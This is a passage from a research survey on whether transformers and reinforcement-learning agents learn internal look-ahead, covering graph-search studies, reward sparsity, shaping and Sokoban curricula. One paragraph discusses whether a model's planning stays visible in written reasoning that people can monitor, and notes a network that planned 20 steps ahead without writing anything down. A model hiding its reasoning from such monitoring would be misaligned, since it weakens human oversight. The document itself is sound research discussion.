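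This is closer to search than tracing a single branch is, because the network computes where each first move leads. But it stores sets of reachable points and does not rank complete plans.

To test whether the network works this way, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered labels and positions in the input to find out what information each important operation used. Across 2,000 test graphs, path merging explained almost all of the trained network's answers, and they found no such algorithm when they applied the same method to an untrained network. They acknowledge that the network could also be using other algorithms or heuristics on some graphs.

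The network also merged inefficiently, often combining smaller sets than the largest ones available. It had more layers than the training puzzles required, so it could solve them without using every layer well. This helps explain why the copy trained on depths up to 12 stopped at 14. In the ideal version above, coverage goes from 8 steps straight to 16, so a network that can manage 12 can also manage 16. A network that merges only as much as its training puzzles require can solve puzzles only slightly deeper than those.

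### How far ahead a given number of layers can look

The theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi, November 2026) uses the same kind of doubling to give a transformer with $k$ layers a look-ahead of $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps (here $k$ counts layers, not branches). The formula follows from the network's construction. The first layer puts the two ends of each connection in the same place, and the second collects the points one step away. Each of the next $k-3$ layers doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses a move. With six layers, three doublings cover eight steps, and the move to the neighbouring point adds a ninth.

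If the goal isn't within range of any unvisited neighbour, the network falls back on ordinary depth-first search and moves to the next unvisited neighbour, or goes back if there is none. The look-ahead test only checks whether the goal is within range, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest route.

The formula gives an achievable distance, not a maximum. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network handled depths up to 20, more than twice the nine steps in the theorem, partly because it didn't also have to keep track of a depth-first search.

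Ma and Sojoudi prove what training can find only for a much simpler case. Their trained model has two layers, the first of which is fixed, and neither is a doubling layer. It learns to copy complete, written-out depth-first searches, with every step scored. All the examples come from one small graph with its labels shuffled. The model learns to move to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and to go back otherwise. They prove that this rule carries over to any graph with the same number of points.

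### Representing a strategy and discovering it

For eight layers, the formula gives a look-ahead of 33 steps, while Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned to look ahead three. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ in width and in how their attention works. But the experiments with disappearing written steps and with five-step training also support the conclusion that, in these experiments, networks were usually limited more by what they learned in training than by what they could represent.

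Xu and colleagues reconcile their results with those of Saparov and colleagues by distinguishing between training on one look-ahead depth and training on many. Looking one step further only requires repeating the same operation once more. A training set with many depths includes some puzzles that a nearly untrained network can solve, and each success makes slightly deeper puzzles easier to learn. With a single depth, the network has to learn the whole chain of operations at once.

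The best theoretical support comes from Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task also involves following a chain of links, but the input supplies only half of them and the network has to learn the rest. In one of their examples, a model reads that John is a quarterback and that there is a football game on Sunday, and has to work out which day he plays. It can do this only if it already knows that quarterbacks play football. With $r$ such pairs of links and $N$ items to choose from, they prove three things:

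- A transformer with $\log_2 r + 1$ layers can represent the solution (if $r$ is a power of two).
- A learner that trains only on the full chain needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with $r$. This holds for any method that learns from approximate averages over its data, which is a common way to model gradient descent.
- If the training set also contains chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $r$ pairs, a number of examples on the order of $r^4N^6$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

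The full chain is hard to learn because a partly correct chain is, on average, no better at predicting the answer than a wrong one. When the training examples mix chain lengths, the shortest chains train the first layer. The later layers receive almost no useful signal until the first layer works. Chains of two pairs can then train the second layer, and so on. The network therefore learns in order of difficulty even though the examples arrive together.

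Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment that varied almost nothing but the mix of depths. They trained one standard transformer on 100,000 examples with chains of one, two and four pairs, and another only on chains of four. Only the first learned the four-pair chains. This is the closest match to the comparison missing from the Sokoban research. The lower bound doesn't apply directly to star graphs, where the input contains every link, but the failure looks very similar.

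*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and Mendel, 2026) proves a related result for models that write out their steps and are rewarded only for the final answer. These models also need enough puzzles with short solutions in the training set.

Besides the mix of depths, the two graph studies differ in whether they reused training graphs. Xu and colleagues' small transformer trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times, so it could reduce its training loss by memorizing them. Saparov and colleagues' network kept receiving new graphs, so memorizing was of little use. Xu and colleagues concede that more data might raise the ceiling, but think this unlikely because the failures are so abrupt and because more data didn't help the open-weight language models. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes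 the failure to learn whole paths to the training objective rather than a shortage of data. Training the small transformer on an unlimited supply of four-step graphs would still be a useful, direct test of the data explanation.

Xu and colleagues also draw a conclusion about safety. If models can't plan many steps ahead in a single forward pass, they have to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks, which people can then monitor. Their experiments support this for strategies that a model would have to discover from puzzles of one depth, but less so for training on varied data, which is how developers train language models. Saparov and colleagues' network learned to look 20 steps ahead without writing anything down, and it needed only six layers and a suitable training set.

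### When mixed depths are not enough

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with 14 different sets of starting weights for each maximum graph size, using 236 million examples per run. Even with balanced graphs, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't solve this problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, they reached an early plateau faster, but a network's size had no clear relation to how long it then took to reach a full solution. Xu and colleagues' experiments showed a similar two-stage pattern, in which size helped more with the first stage than with the second.

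Writing out the search didn't remove the difficulty either. Networks that learned to produce a depth-first search one step at a time needed only three layers, but they still performed poorly on larger graphs. Xu and colleagues' models had handled written steps easily, probably because tracing a star graph backwards involves no choices and most of those models already had extensive training.

Adding deeper puzzles to the training data can make a network less likely to learn the correct algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained networks to decide which points in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this perfectly for graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected points has at most $3^L$ steps. If most of the training graphs are within this limit,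 training favours the correct algorithm. If too many are beyond it, training favours a shortcut that treats two points as connected when both have many connections.

Ye and colleagues had noticed the problem in ordinary two-layer transformers, which were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-point chains. The longest route in those chains is nine steps, which is within the simplified model's limit for two layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the failure. When they removed the training graphs that exceeded this limit, both kinds of transformer learned the correct algorithm. Star graphs have no such shortcut, which may be why networks trained on star graphs too deep for them learned only to guess.

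The design of the network matters too. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on the same mixture of graphs, with solutions of three to six steps. Each network had to decide which of two points could be reached from the start. One version answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one had six identical "pause" tokens added to its input, which gave it extra positions for computation. The other two fed their internal state back into the network for six rounds before answering. On new graphs with three to six steps, the version that answered immediately did somewhat worse than the other four, which all did very well.

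On graphs with seven to twelve steps, the two versions that fed their state back did best, and the version that wrote out proofs did worst. The three versions that didn't feed their state back had relied largely on shortcuts. In these graphs, the correct point tended to have fewer incoming connections than the wrong one, and the immediate and pause-token versions used this difference to choose between them. When Cheng and Zhang reversed the difference without changing the correct answer, the accuracy of both versions dropped sharply. The proof-writing version chose its first step partly by counting the connections of the start's neighbours.

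The version that had to answer from its fed-back states alone shows the clearest signs of step-by-step look-ahead. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differed only in two swapped connections, which reversed the correct answer, and copied the internal state from one graph's run into the other's. When the swap was close to the start, copying an early state changed the answer. When it was further away, only copying later states did, as one would expect if the network moves outwards from the start round by round. The pause-token version, trained on the same puzzles, showed no such pattern.

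## Delayed and sparse reward

Xu and colleagues gave the network no credit for tracing half of a star-graph branch, but they showed it the correct first point for every training graph. An agent that learns from reward is never shown a correct move. If it earns reward only for finished solutions, it has to solve a puzzle by luck before it can learn anything.

Sparse reward might favour planning, because it removes the small, immediate rewards that an agent could chase without looking ahead. But it also removes most of the information that training depends on, which might stop the agent from learning at all.

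### Delayed, sparse and misleading reward

Delayed reward arrives many steps after the move that earned it. Sparse reward arrives rarely, so most attempts earn nothing. Misleading reward favours a bad move over a good one in the short run. The two-box Sokoban level from the introduction has all three to some degree. The decisive push comes at move three, but the large reward comes at move nineteen. A player who moves at random will almost never collect that reward, while the greedy push earns 1 immediately.

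Delay and sparsity can also occur separately. Every chess game has a result, though it comes long after the opening. A lottery jackpot is rare, but the winning ticket is easy to identify.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions that earn more than the base reward, and argues that low density is not a reliable sign of difficulty. For example, an agent might have to reach the end of a corridor ten squares to its right, moving one square left or right at a time. On a combination lock, it might have to enter ten binary digits, with a wrong digit sending it back to the start. Both tasks have ten positions with two possible moves at each, and only one of those 20 moves is rewarded, so both have a density of 1 in 20. But an agent that moves at random needs about 2,000 moves on average to open the lock and only about 110 to reach the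 end of the corridor, where a wrong move sets it back just one square.

### The discount factor as a horizon

A low discount factor can give an agent a short horizon even if its network could look much further ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban agents with $\gamma = 0.97$. The median solution length in the unfiltered training levels is 30 moves, and a reward 30 moves away has a weight of $\gamma^{30} = 0.40$ in the return, so the reward of 10 for finishing a level counts as 4.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight would be 0.042 and the same reward would count as 0.42, less than the 1 the agent gets for putting any box on a target now.

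In the two-box level with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$, the nineteen-move solution has a return of about 5.7 and the greedy push about −2.2. The two returns are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.85. Below that value, the greedy push has the higher return, so even an agent that looked ahead perfectly would make it. Researchers should therefore check the discount factor before concluding from this push that an agent can't look ahead.

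This reversal happens only when a nearer reward is available. If the only reward came from finishing the level and steps carried no penalty, a solution would have a higher return than a dead end at any discount factor above zero. The signal would still weaken with distance from the solution, making it harder to distinguish from training noise.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the discount factor during training. Agents had to collect 40 rewards scattered around two centres on a grid, and the experiment also varied how widely the rewards were scattered. Agents did better with less discounting when the rewards were more spread out. The experiment measured how much reward the agents collected, which doesn't show whether agents trained with less discounting planned further ahead or just valued distant rewards more.

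### Reward shaping

Designers often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, at the risk of teaching it to collect those rewards instead of solving the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number that scores each position, and adds the change in potential to the original reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula with $\gamma = 0.99$ to make a dense-reward version of DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The ordinary version rewards the agent only at the goal.

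When we add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode, each intermediate position's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the starting position, so the shaping rewards don't change the ranking of policies.

The usual Sokoban reward comes close to this form. If $\Phi$ is the number of boxes on targets, then without discounting, the +1 for placing a box and the −1 for taking one off are exactly the changes in potential. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$, the agent should instead get 0.8 for placing a box and then lose 0.2 at every step while the box stays there. The discounted losses add up to 0.8, so placing a box early gains nothing overall.

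The usual reward leaves out this per-step penalty, which is why it can rank the greedy push above the solution. With exact shaping at $\gamma = 0.8$, the return in the two-box level is −0.31 for the solution and −0.50 for the greedy push, so the solution again ranks higher. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the missing penalty is only 0.03 per step, and the usual reward already ranks the two correctly. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained still places its first box too early in some levels. The reward for placing boxes may encourage this mistake, but the agent could also make it because its plan is unfinished.

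Other forms of intermediate reward can also be safe. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which they are safe, which is that every action that maximizes the total intermediate reward also maximizes the final outcome. The condition covers every such action because an agent may choose a bad action when it ties with a good one.

### Why sparse reward might favour look-ahead

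Suppose a designer used the best possible potential, the return that a perfect player would get from each position. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that the immediate reward would then measure exactly how good each action is, and a player who always took the action with the highest immediate reward would play perfectly. This player would not need to look ahead, but without the intermediate rewards it would have no guidance for choosing actions.

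This argument is weaker than it looks for a trained network, because the network receives a move's reward only after choosing the move, so it has to predict the reward from the board. To predict the perfect reward for pushing box A into the corridor, it would have to detect that the push makes the level unsolvable, which takes look-ahead or a good heuristic. Perfect shaping would speed up learning, but the network would still have to solve the same puzzle when choosing a move.

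A network can predict a crude intermediate reward, such as one for placing a box on a target, just by detecting a box next to a target, so a reactive rule can collect much of it. Sparse reward might therefore favour look-ahead mainly by removing rewards that are easy to predict. However, an agent could learn the reactive rule early in training and improve later, so the final network might be the same with or without the intermediate rewards.

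### Why sparse reward might prevent learning

Suppose a puzzle requires $H$ correct steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the agent earns the final reward with probability

$$p^H$$

An agent that guesses between two options at each step solves a five-step puzzle once in 32 attempts and a thirty-step puzzle about once in a billion. Raising $p$, the probability of choosing correctly at each step, from 0.5 to 0.6 is a substantial improvement, but the agent still solves the thirty-step puzzle only once in about 4.5 million attempts. Much later, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts its success rate from 4 to 21 percent. Judged by its success rate alone, the agent seems to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly.

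Policy gradient is the basic method of adjusting a policy in proportion to reward. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the correct solutions the model has just produced. A model that never produces a correct solution therefore has no training data.

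Many current methods generate several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforce those that score better than the rest. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and none is reinforced. With eight attempts at a thirty-step puzzle and $p = 0.9$, at least one attempt succeeds 29 percent of the time. With $p = 0.5$, this happens for fewer than one puzzle in a hundred million.

The $H$ in this formula counts steps that all have to be right, which can be far fewer than the moves in a solution. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analyse a task in which the number of steps has little effect on learning time. An agent moves by choosing a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for finishing close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target and with the number of spatial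 dimensions. If the agent starts six target-widths away instead of three, learning takes roughly 100,000 times as long. The width here includes the spread of the agent's random exploration, so exploring more makes the target effectively larger. But dividing the same journey into more steps doesn't make the agent slower to learn to reach the target. Because the reward comes at the end, the agent first learns to reach the target and then learns to straighten its path, which takes comparatively little time.

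In that task, only the sum counts, so the agent can make up for an error in one step with any other step. A Sokoban player can't recover after pushing a box into a corner. The model therefore shows that delay alone can be fairly harmless, as Laidlaw and colleagues also found with the effective horizon, but not that long puzzles with irreversible mistakes are easy to learn.

### Learning to follow a chain from the final answer alone

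Ran-Milo and colleagues studied when a transformer can learn a multi-step procedure if it earns reward only for its final answer. Their task uses two separate chains of numbered points, such as these:

```
3 -> 7 -> 1 -> 5
8 -> 2 -> 6 -> 4
```

The model receives all the connections in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and must output the last point of that point's chain. If the start is 7, the answer is 5. The model may output other points first, and the attempt ends when it outputs either endpoint, 5 or 4. The reward is 1 for the correct endpoint and 0 for the other, so guessing works half the time.

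They first prove that the model needs to write intermediate steps, because for any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long for a transformer to reliably give the answer immediately. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture about shallow circuits. The result fits the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found, since a fixed number of doublings can only cover chains up to a certain length. If the model can write one point at a time, a single layer is enough, because each step only requires finding the connection that leads out of the current point.

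The reward doesn't depend on using this efficient method. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct another set of weights that makes the model move back and forth along the correct chain, mostly backwards, until it happens to reach the end. Its answers are just as accurate and earn the same reward, however many steps it takes.

Which method the model learns, if any, depends on how many easy puzzles the training set contains. The team define a training set's $s$-simplicity mass as the share of puzzles that start at most $s$ steps from the end of their chain. If a tenth of the puzzles start within three steps of the end, the 3-simplicity mass is 0.1. They prove two results about a simplified one-layer transformer that initially has a slight preference for moving forwards over moving backwards:

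- **With easy puzzles.** Let $n$ be the length of the chains, and suppose a share $c$ of the puzzles start within some constant number of steps of the end. After training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model moves forwards at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for every starting point, including those further from the end than any in training.
- **Without easy puzzles.** Suppose every puzzle starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain. The model's behaviour then stays almost exactly as it was at the start of training, for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

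The positive result also requires that there be no puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof, since their experiments succeeded with such puzzles included.

The proofs turn on long jumps, which are steps that change the model's distance from the end of its chain by two or more, whether or not it also switches chains. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one such jump, and $S$ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

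$$(1-h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose the model makes a long jump with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves forwards. It solves 75.6 percent of three-step puzzles and almost exactly 50 percent of fifty-step ones. Reducing the jump probability to 0.19 raises success by about one percentage point on three-step puzzles but by less than a thousandth of a point on fifty-step puzzles, so the longer puzzles provide almost no training signal for making fewer jumps.

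Small experiments without most of the simplifications agreed with the theory. With starting points spread evenly along chains of twelve points, the model solved 99.3 percent of test puzzles, and solved 94.2 percent by walking straight along the chain. In another run, it trained only on puzzles of up to four steps and then solved every test puzzle, including those that took eleven steps.

### Mixed and hard training sets for language models

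Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the same idea on language models. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations, some of whose variables depended on others, and the model had to find the value of one variable. It could write out its reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. "Hard-$n$" training sets contained only problems of the highest difficulty, and "Mixed-$n$" sets a range of difficulties up to that level. For the two ready-made language models in the table, the test problems had a longest chain of fourteen dependencies, while chains in the Mixed-10 set had at most nine.

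| Model | Trained on hard problems only | Trained on a mixture up to the test difficulty | Trained on a mixture of easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% (Hard-15) | 96.2% (Mixed-15) | 91.6% (Mixed-10) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% (Hard-15) | 99.3% (Mixed-15) | 98.6% (Mixed-10) |
| Small model pre-trained on similar arithmetic | 43.2% (Hard-20) | 84.8% (Mixed-20) | 78.7% (Mixed-17) |

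For Qwen and Llama, every answer was 0 or 1, so training on hard problems alone left them at about the level of guessing. The small model's scores aren't comparable with theirs, because it got credit if any of 128 attempts was right. The easiest problems in its mixtures also took ten arithmetic operations, roughly the limit of its pre-training. A puzzle with many steps can therefore be "simple" relative to what a model can already do.

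A mixed training set is more varied as well as easier, so the team tested whether variety explained the benefit. They trained Qwen on two sets, each with three difficulty levels and the hardest level equally common in both. Qwen scored 96.8 percent on the hardest problems after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9 percent after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The number of levels therefore can't explain the benefit of easier problems.

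However, training only on very simple problems also failed to prepare the language models for the hard ones. On the chain task, by contrast, training on puzzles of up to four steps was enough. This may be because following a chain repeats one operation, while the equations can branch, so a model has to track several values at once. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave open how much difficulty a training set needs.

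In a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies, they used GPT-5.1 to judge 100 correct solutions from the trained model. By its judgment, 98 traced the chain back from the target and then computed the values forwards. Nobody taught the model this efficient procedure directly. The procedure isn't search as defined earlier, because there is only one chain to follow and the model looks ahead in its written output instead of inside a forward pass.

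### Progress from easy puzzles to harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how difficult the next puzzle can be before this kind of training fails. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks the model's final answer. The model in this paper starts in one of $d$ states and has to apply $L$ instructions in the right order to find the final state. It can already carry out any single instruction, but has to learn which one comes next.

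They prove that the model learns puzzles from the final reward alone up to a critical length, which depends on how reliably it carries out single instructions. Beyond twice that length, the model starts out guessing, and the training signal is exponentially small in $L$. The same model can learn much longer puzzles if training shows it the correct state after every instruction. This is strong theoretical evidence that infrequent feedback can cause the failure, although showing the model each state also supplies correct answers, which a denser reward would not.

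Their main formula resembles $p^H$. Let $\Delta$ be the model's margin at each step, meaning the probability it gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. When the correct state clearly stands out, the training signal from puzzles of length $L$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The signal is weak when $\Delta$ is low, because the model almost never succeeds, and when $\Delta$ is close to 1, because there is little left to learn. The table gives the signal's value for three lengths, using the same $\Delta$ for each. This is a simplification, since longer inputs spread the model's attention more thinly.

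| Margin $\Delta$ | 5 instructions | 15 instructions | 45 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.000009 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At a margin of 0.5, the model learns only from the five-instruction puzzles. Once these have raised the margin to 0.8, the signal from fifteen-instruction puzzles is more than 400 times as strong as it was at 0.5. The fifteen-instruction puzzles then help raise the margin until the longest puzzles become useful. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. The order is not scheduled, since every training batch contains puzzles of all lengths.

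If the intermediate lengths are missing, the model has to rely on the shortest puzzles to make progress on the longer ones, while the training signal from the shortest puzzles fades. Huang and colleagues prove that the model then plateaus for a long time after mastering each length before improving quickly on the next. In a small experiment, models trained only on puzzles with 15 or 45 instructions made almost no progress. When the training set mixed lengths of 5, 15 and 45, models improved on each length in turn. With only 5 and 35, success on the 35-instruction puzzles stayed near zero for the whole run, even though they are shorter than the 45-instruction puzzles in the other mix.

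They saw a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but was still at zero after 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers, so the critical length depends on the model. When the training set contained closely spaced lengths, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one. Accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero when the gaps were wide.

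This is compatible with the positive result of Ran-Milo and colleagues, which allows a training set with only very easy and very hard puzzles. Both theories predict that a model will eventually get across a wide gap in difficulty. Huang and colleagues also estimate how long this takes, and a practical training run may stop before then.

Both groups study tasks with one correct procedure, so the model never has to choose between routes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover planning or search. The same difficulty would presumably arise in planning and search, perhaps more severely, because a partly learned search procedure may not improve the success rate on any puzzle. Their formula, by contrast, assumes that the model can already perform each step and that every small gain in reliability helps.

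### The price of waiting in Sokoban

The Sokoban agents that learned to plan were trained with frequent reward. An agent that solves a four-box level in 30 moves gets 4 for the boxes and 10 for finishing, and loses 3 for its steps, for an undiscounted total of 11. After 120 steps, an agent that got stuck with three boxes placed has a total of −9, and one that placed none has −12. Because the agents were rewarded for partial progress, they were not trained on outcomes alone.

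Taufeeque and colleagues changed one part of this reward when they let the DRC(3,3) wait instead of walking in circles. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. They trained these versions for 800 million steps.

The agents solved between 60 and 70 percent of medium levels. They waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, and they circled less, so the total time they spent on both decreased only slightly. This is good evidence that much of the circling serves to gain time, because a smaller penalty for waiting would be unlikely to reduce accidental circling.

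The two-box level shows why such delays can be worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and a penalty of 0.1 per step, waiting six steps before starting lowers the return of the nineteen-move solution from 5.7 to 4.2. The greedy push returns only −2.2, so an agent that needs six steps to find the solution should take them. The return drops by about 0.96 because the solution's rewards arrive six steps later, and by another 0.56 because of the penalties during the wait. Halving the penalty would reduce the loss from waiting by only 0.28, which may help explain why the agents didn't spend more time waiting overall.

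The experiment links a change in reward to how an agent uses its time for computation. But it changed the penalty for thinking and left the rewards for boxes and for finishing unchanged, so it can't show whether an agent would plan more or less if only finished levels earned reward.

### Reward density and look-ahead inside the network

No published experiment seems to have varied how often a network receives reward in training and then measured look-ahead inside it. Several come close, but most measure only success.

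*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator to produce clips that solve mazes, Sokoban levels and FlowFree puzzles, in which the player connects coloured dots without crossing lines. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 66.1 percent of mazes but only 2.9 percent of Sokoban levels and 2.4 percent of FlowFree puzzles. Rewards for partial progress mattered most for the puzzles it rarely solved, as expected from $p^H$. With these rewards, its success rate rose to 72.2 percent on mazes, about 6 percent on Sokoban and 7.9 percent on FlowFree. Half of the Sokoban reward was for making legal moves, so some of the gain there may come from following the rules more reliably rather than from better planning.

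*CubeBench* (2025) gave language-model agents extra progress scores at test time, while they tried to solve a Rubik's Cube. The scores generally helped on short tasks, but every model failed every long task with or without them. On one task, GPT-5 did worse with two kinds of score than with none, perhaps because they conflicted with its own strategy. The experiment didn't train the models, which are now more than a year old, so the results show how agents use feedback but not what they would learn from it.

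*MDP Playground* (2019), an older set of test environments, lets researchers vary reward density while keeping the rest of the task fixed. In its experiments, an agent trained with the A3C algorithm did better with denser reward, but a version with an LSTM memory did worse. The researchers suggested that more rewarding states made it harder for the memory to settle on one of them. A DRC uses memory to carry a plan from move to move, so denser reward may not always help it. However, the researchers didn't look inside the agents, and they called for more investigation.

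Wang, Shen and colleagues examined the internals of a one-layer transformer that they trained to find paths in a fixed graph of 100 points. They compared two rewards. With the outcome reward, the model got 1 only if its whole path was valid. With the process reward, it got 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 each time it used a connection that didn't exist. In Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, the outcome reward produced biased estimates and the process reward removed the bias.

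They also inspected the weights and found that reinforcement learning recovered the graph's connections better than supervised training did. But because the graph never changed, the model could store the connections in its weights and choose each step from just the current point and the target. This is closer to using a memorized map than to looking ahead in a new puzzle. With policy gradient, the variety of paths the model produced kept shrinking even after it reached perfect accuracy on its training problems. A final reward of this kind does nothing to preserve alternative routes once one route works.

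*Exploring Exploration* (2020) proposes a behavioural test that would suit this question. Children and artificial agents explore a maze with either a single reward at the goal or a trail of rewards leading to it, and the experimenter later blocks the best route. The researchers predicted that those who had followed the trail would take longer to find a way round. An agent that found one quickly might have planned a new route, or it might have explored more of the maze beforehand, so the test would work better alongside probes.

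The comparison suggested earlier for easy and hard Sokoban levels could also be used to test the effect of reward. Researchers could train three groups of DRC copies on the same levels and with the same discount factor: one with the usual reward, one with exact potential-based shaping, and one with reward only for finishing. The unfiltered levels probably include enough easy ones for the last group to start learning. If sparse reward favours look-ahead, the copies rewarded only for finishing should form correct plans earlier in a level than equally successful copies trained with the usual reward.

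## Curricula that move from easy to hard

Agents learn little from puzzles they never solve, so researchers often train them on easier ones first. A schedule that changes the difficulty over time is called a curriculum. A fixed training set can have a similar effect if it contains enough easy puzzles, as the work on simplicity mass and the relay effect showed, but a curriculum also controls the order in which the agent sees them. To get puzzles of suitable difficulty, researchers have removed boxes from Sokoban levels, scrambled puzzles backward from the goal, linked short problems into longer chains, and let a program choose or build levels that suit the agent's current ability.

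### Fewer boxes first

The Sokoban level XSokoban_29 has sixteen boxes, and four modern solvers had failed to solve it. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained a network for this one level. In each round they generated 500 easier versions by keeping the walls and choosing $m$ of the boxes and $m$ of the targets at random. They started with two boxes and added another whenever the success rate had not improved for five rounds.

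The curriculum didn't require a fixed success rate before moving to harder versions, because some of the easier versions have no solution. Suppose a level has two rooms, each with two boxes and two targets, and boxes can't pass between the rooms. If an easier version keeps two of the four boxes and two of the four targets, chosen at random, it is unsolvable half the time because one room has more boxes than targets.

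The network estimates how promising each push is and how many pushes remain. Before every push, a program runs a Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 rounds. In each round, the search follows promising pushes to a position it hasn't evaluated yet, uses the network to evaluate that position, and updates its estimates for the earlier pushes. The network then trains on the results of the search. With two boxes, the search can find solutions even when the network is untrained, which gets the learning started.

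With a limit of 24 hours per level, this system solved four of six levels that the modern solvers had failed to solve, including XSokoban_29 in 9.1 hours. Sokolution, a specialized solver, solved only one of the six within the same limit, although it ran without the learning system's five graphics processors.

Feng and colleagues also compared how running time grew as they added boxes to XSokoban_29. It grew exponentially for Sokolution and for a general planning program, but almost polynomially for the learning system. Sokolution was much faster than the learning system with few boxes, but the learning system needed almost no extra time to go from fifteen boxes to sixteen. The comparison is loose, because the solvers' times are for single puzzles, while the learning system's time is the total training time until it solved 95 percent of the versions with $m$ boxes. It also covers only one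 level.

The number of starting positions the system explored is better evidence that the network learned something general about the level. With $m$ boxes there are $\binom{16}{m}^2$ possible starting positions, which is 14,400 for two boxes and about 166 million for eight. The system had to see almost every position with two or three boxes before it moved on. After that, the number it explored stayed at roughly the same order of magnitude while the number of possible positions grew rapidly.

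However, the network got worse at easier versions as it learned harder ones. Feng and colleagues saved a copy of the network at each stage and tested every copy on every number of boxes. The copy from the thirteen-box stage could already solve the full level, but later copies did worse and worse on positions with few boxes. On eight-box positions, the final network predicted distances and pushes less accurately than the copy from the eight-box stage, so the tree search had too little guidance to find solutions.

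Each round of training used only positions from that round, so the network was no longer training on the early levels, which probably contributed to the forgetting. Still, a network that had learned a general search procedure should probably handle two boxes at least as well as sixteen. This network seems to have learned estimates suited to the positions it was currently training on. The study measured solved puzzles and prediction accuracy, and the tree search supplied much of the look-ahead. An accurate estimate of the remaining distance could come from look-ahead inside the network or from a good heuristic.

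### A bandit that picks the next puzzle

The number of boxes is a convenient measure of difficulty, but many puzzles have no equivalent. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, therefore let a bandit algorithm choose the training puzzles. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns from experience which ones give high rewards. Here each option is a puzzle, and the reward is high when the result of an attempt differs from the results of earlier attempts at that puzzle.

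For each puzzle $i$, the algorithm keeps a running average $h_i$ of past results, starting at 0. An attempt has the result $x_i = 1$ if it succeeds and $x_i = 0$ if it fails. The payoff and the new average are

$$r_i = (x_i - h_i)^2, \qquad h_i \leftarrow \alpha h_i + (1-\alpha)x_i$$

where $\alpha$ determines how slowly the average changes. A puzzle that the system has never solved pays nothing when it fails again. With $\alpha = 0.9$, its first success pays 1 and raises the average to 0.1, and a second success pays 0.81. After twenty successes in a row, the next one pays only about 0.015. The algorithm thus favours puzzles that the system has just begun to solve.

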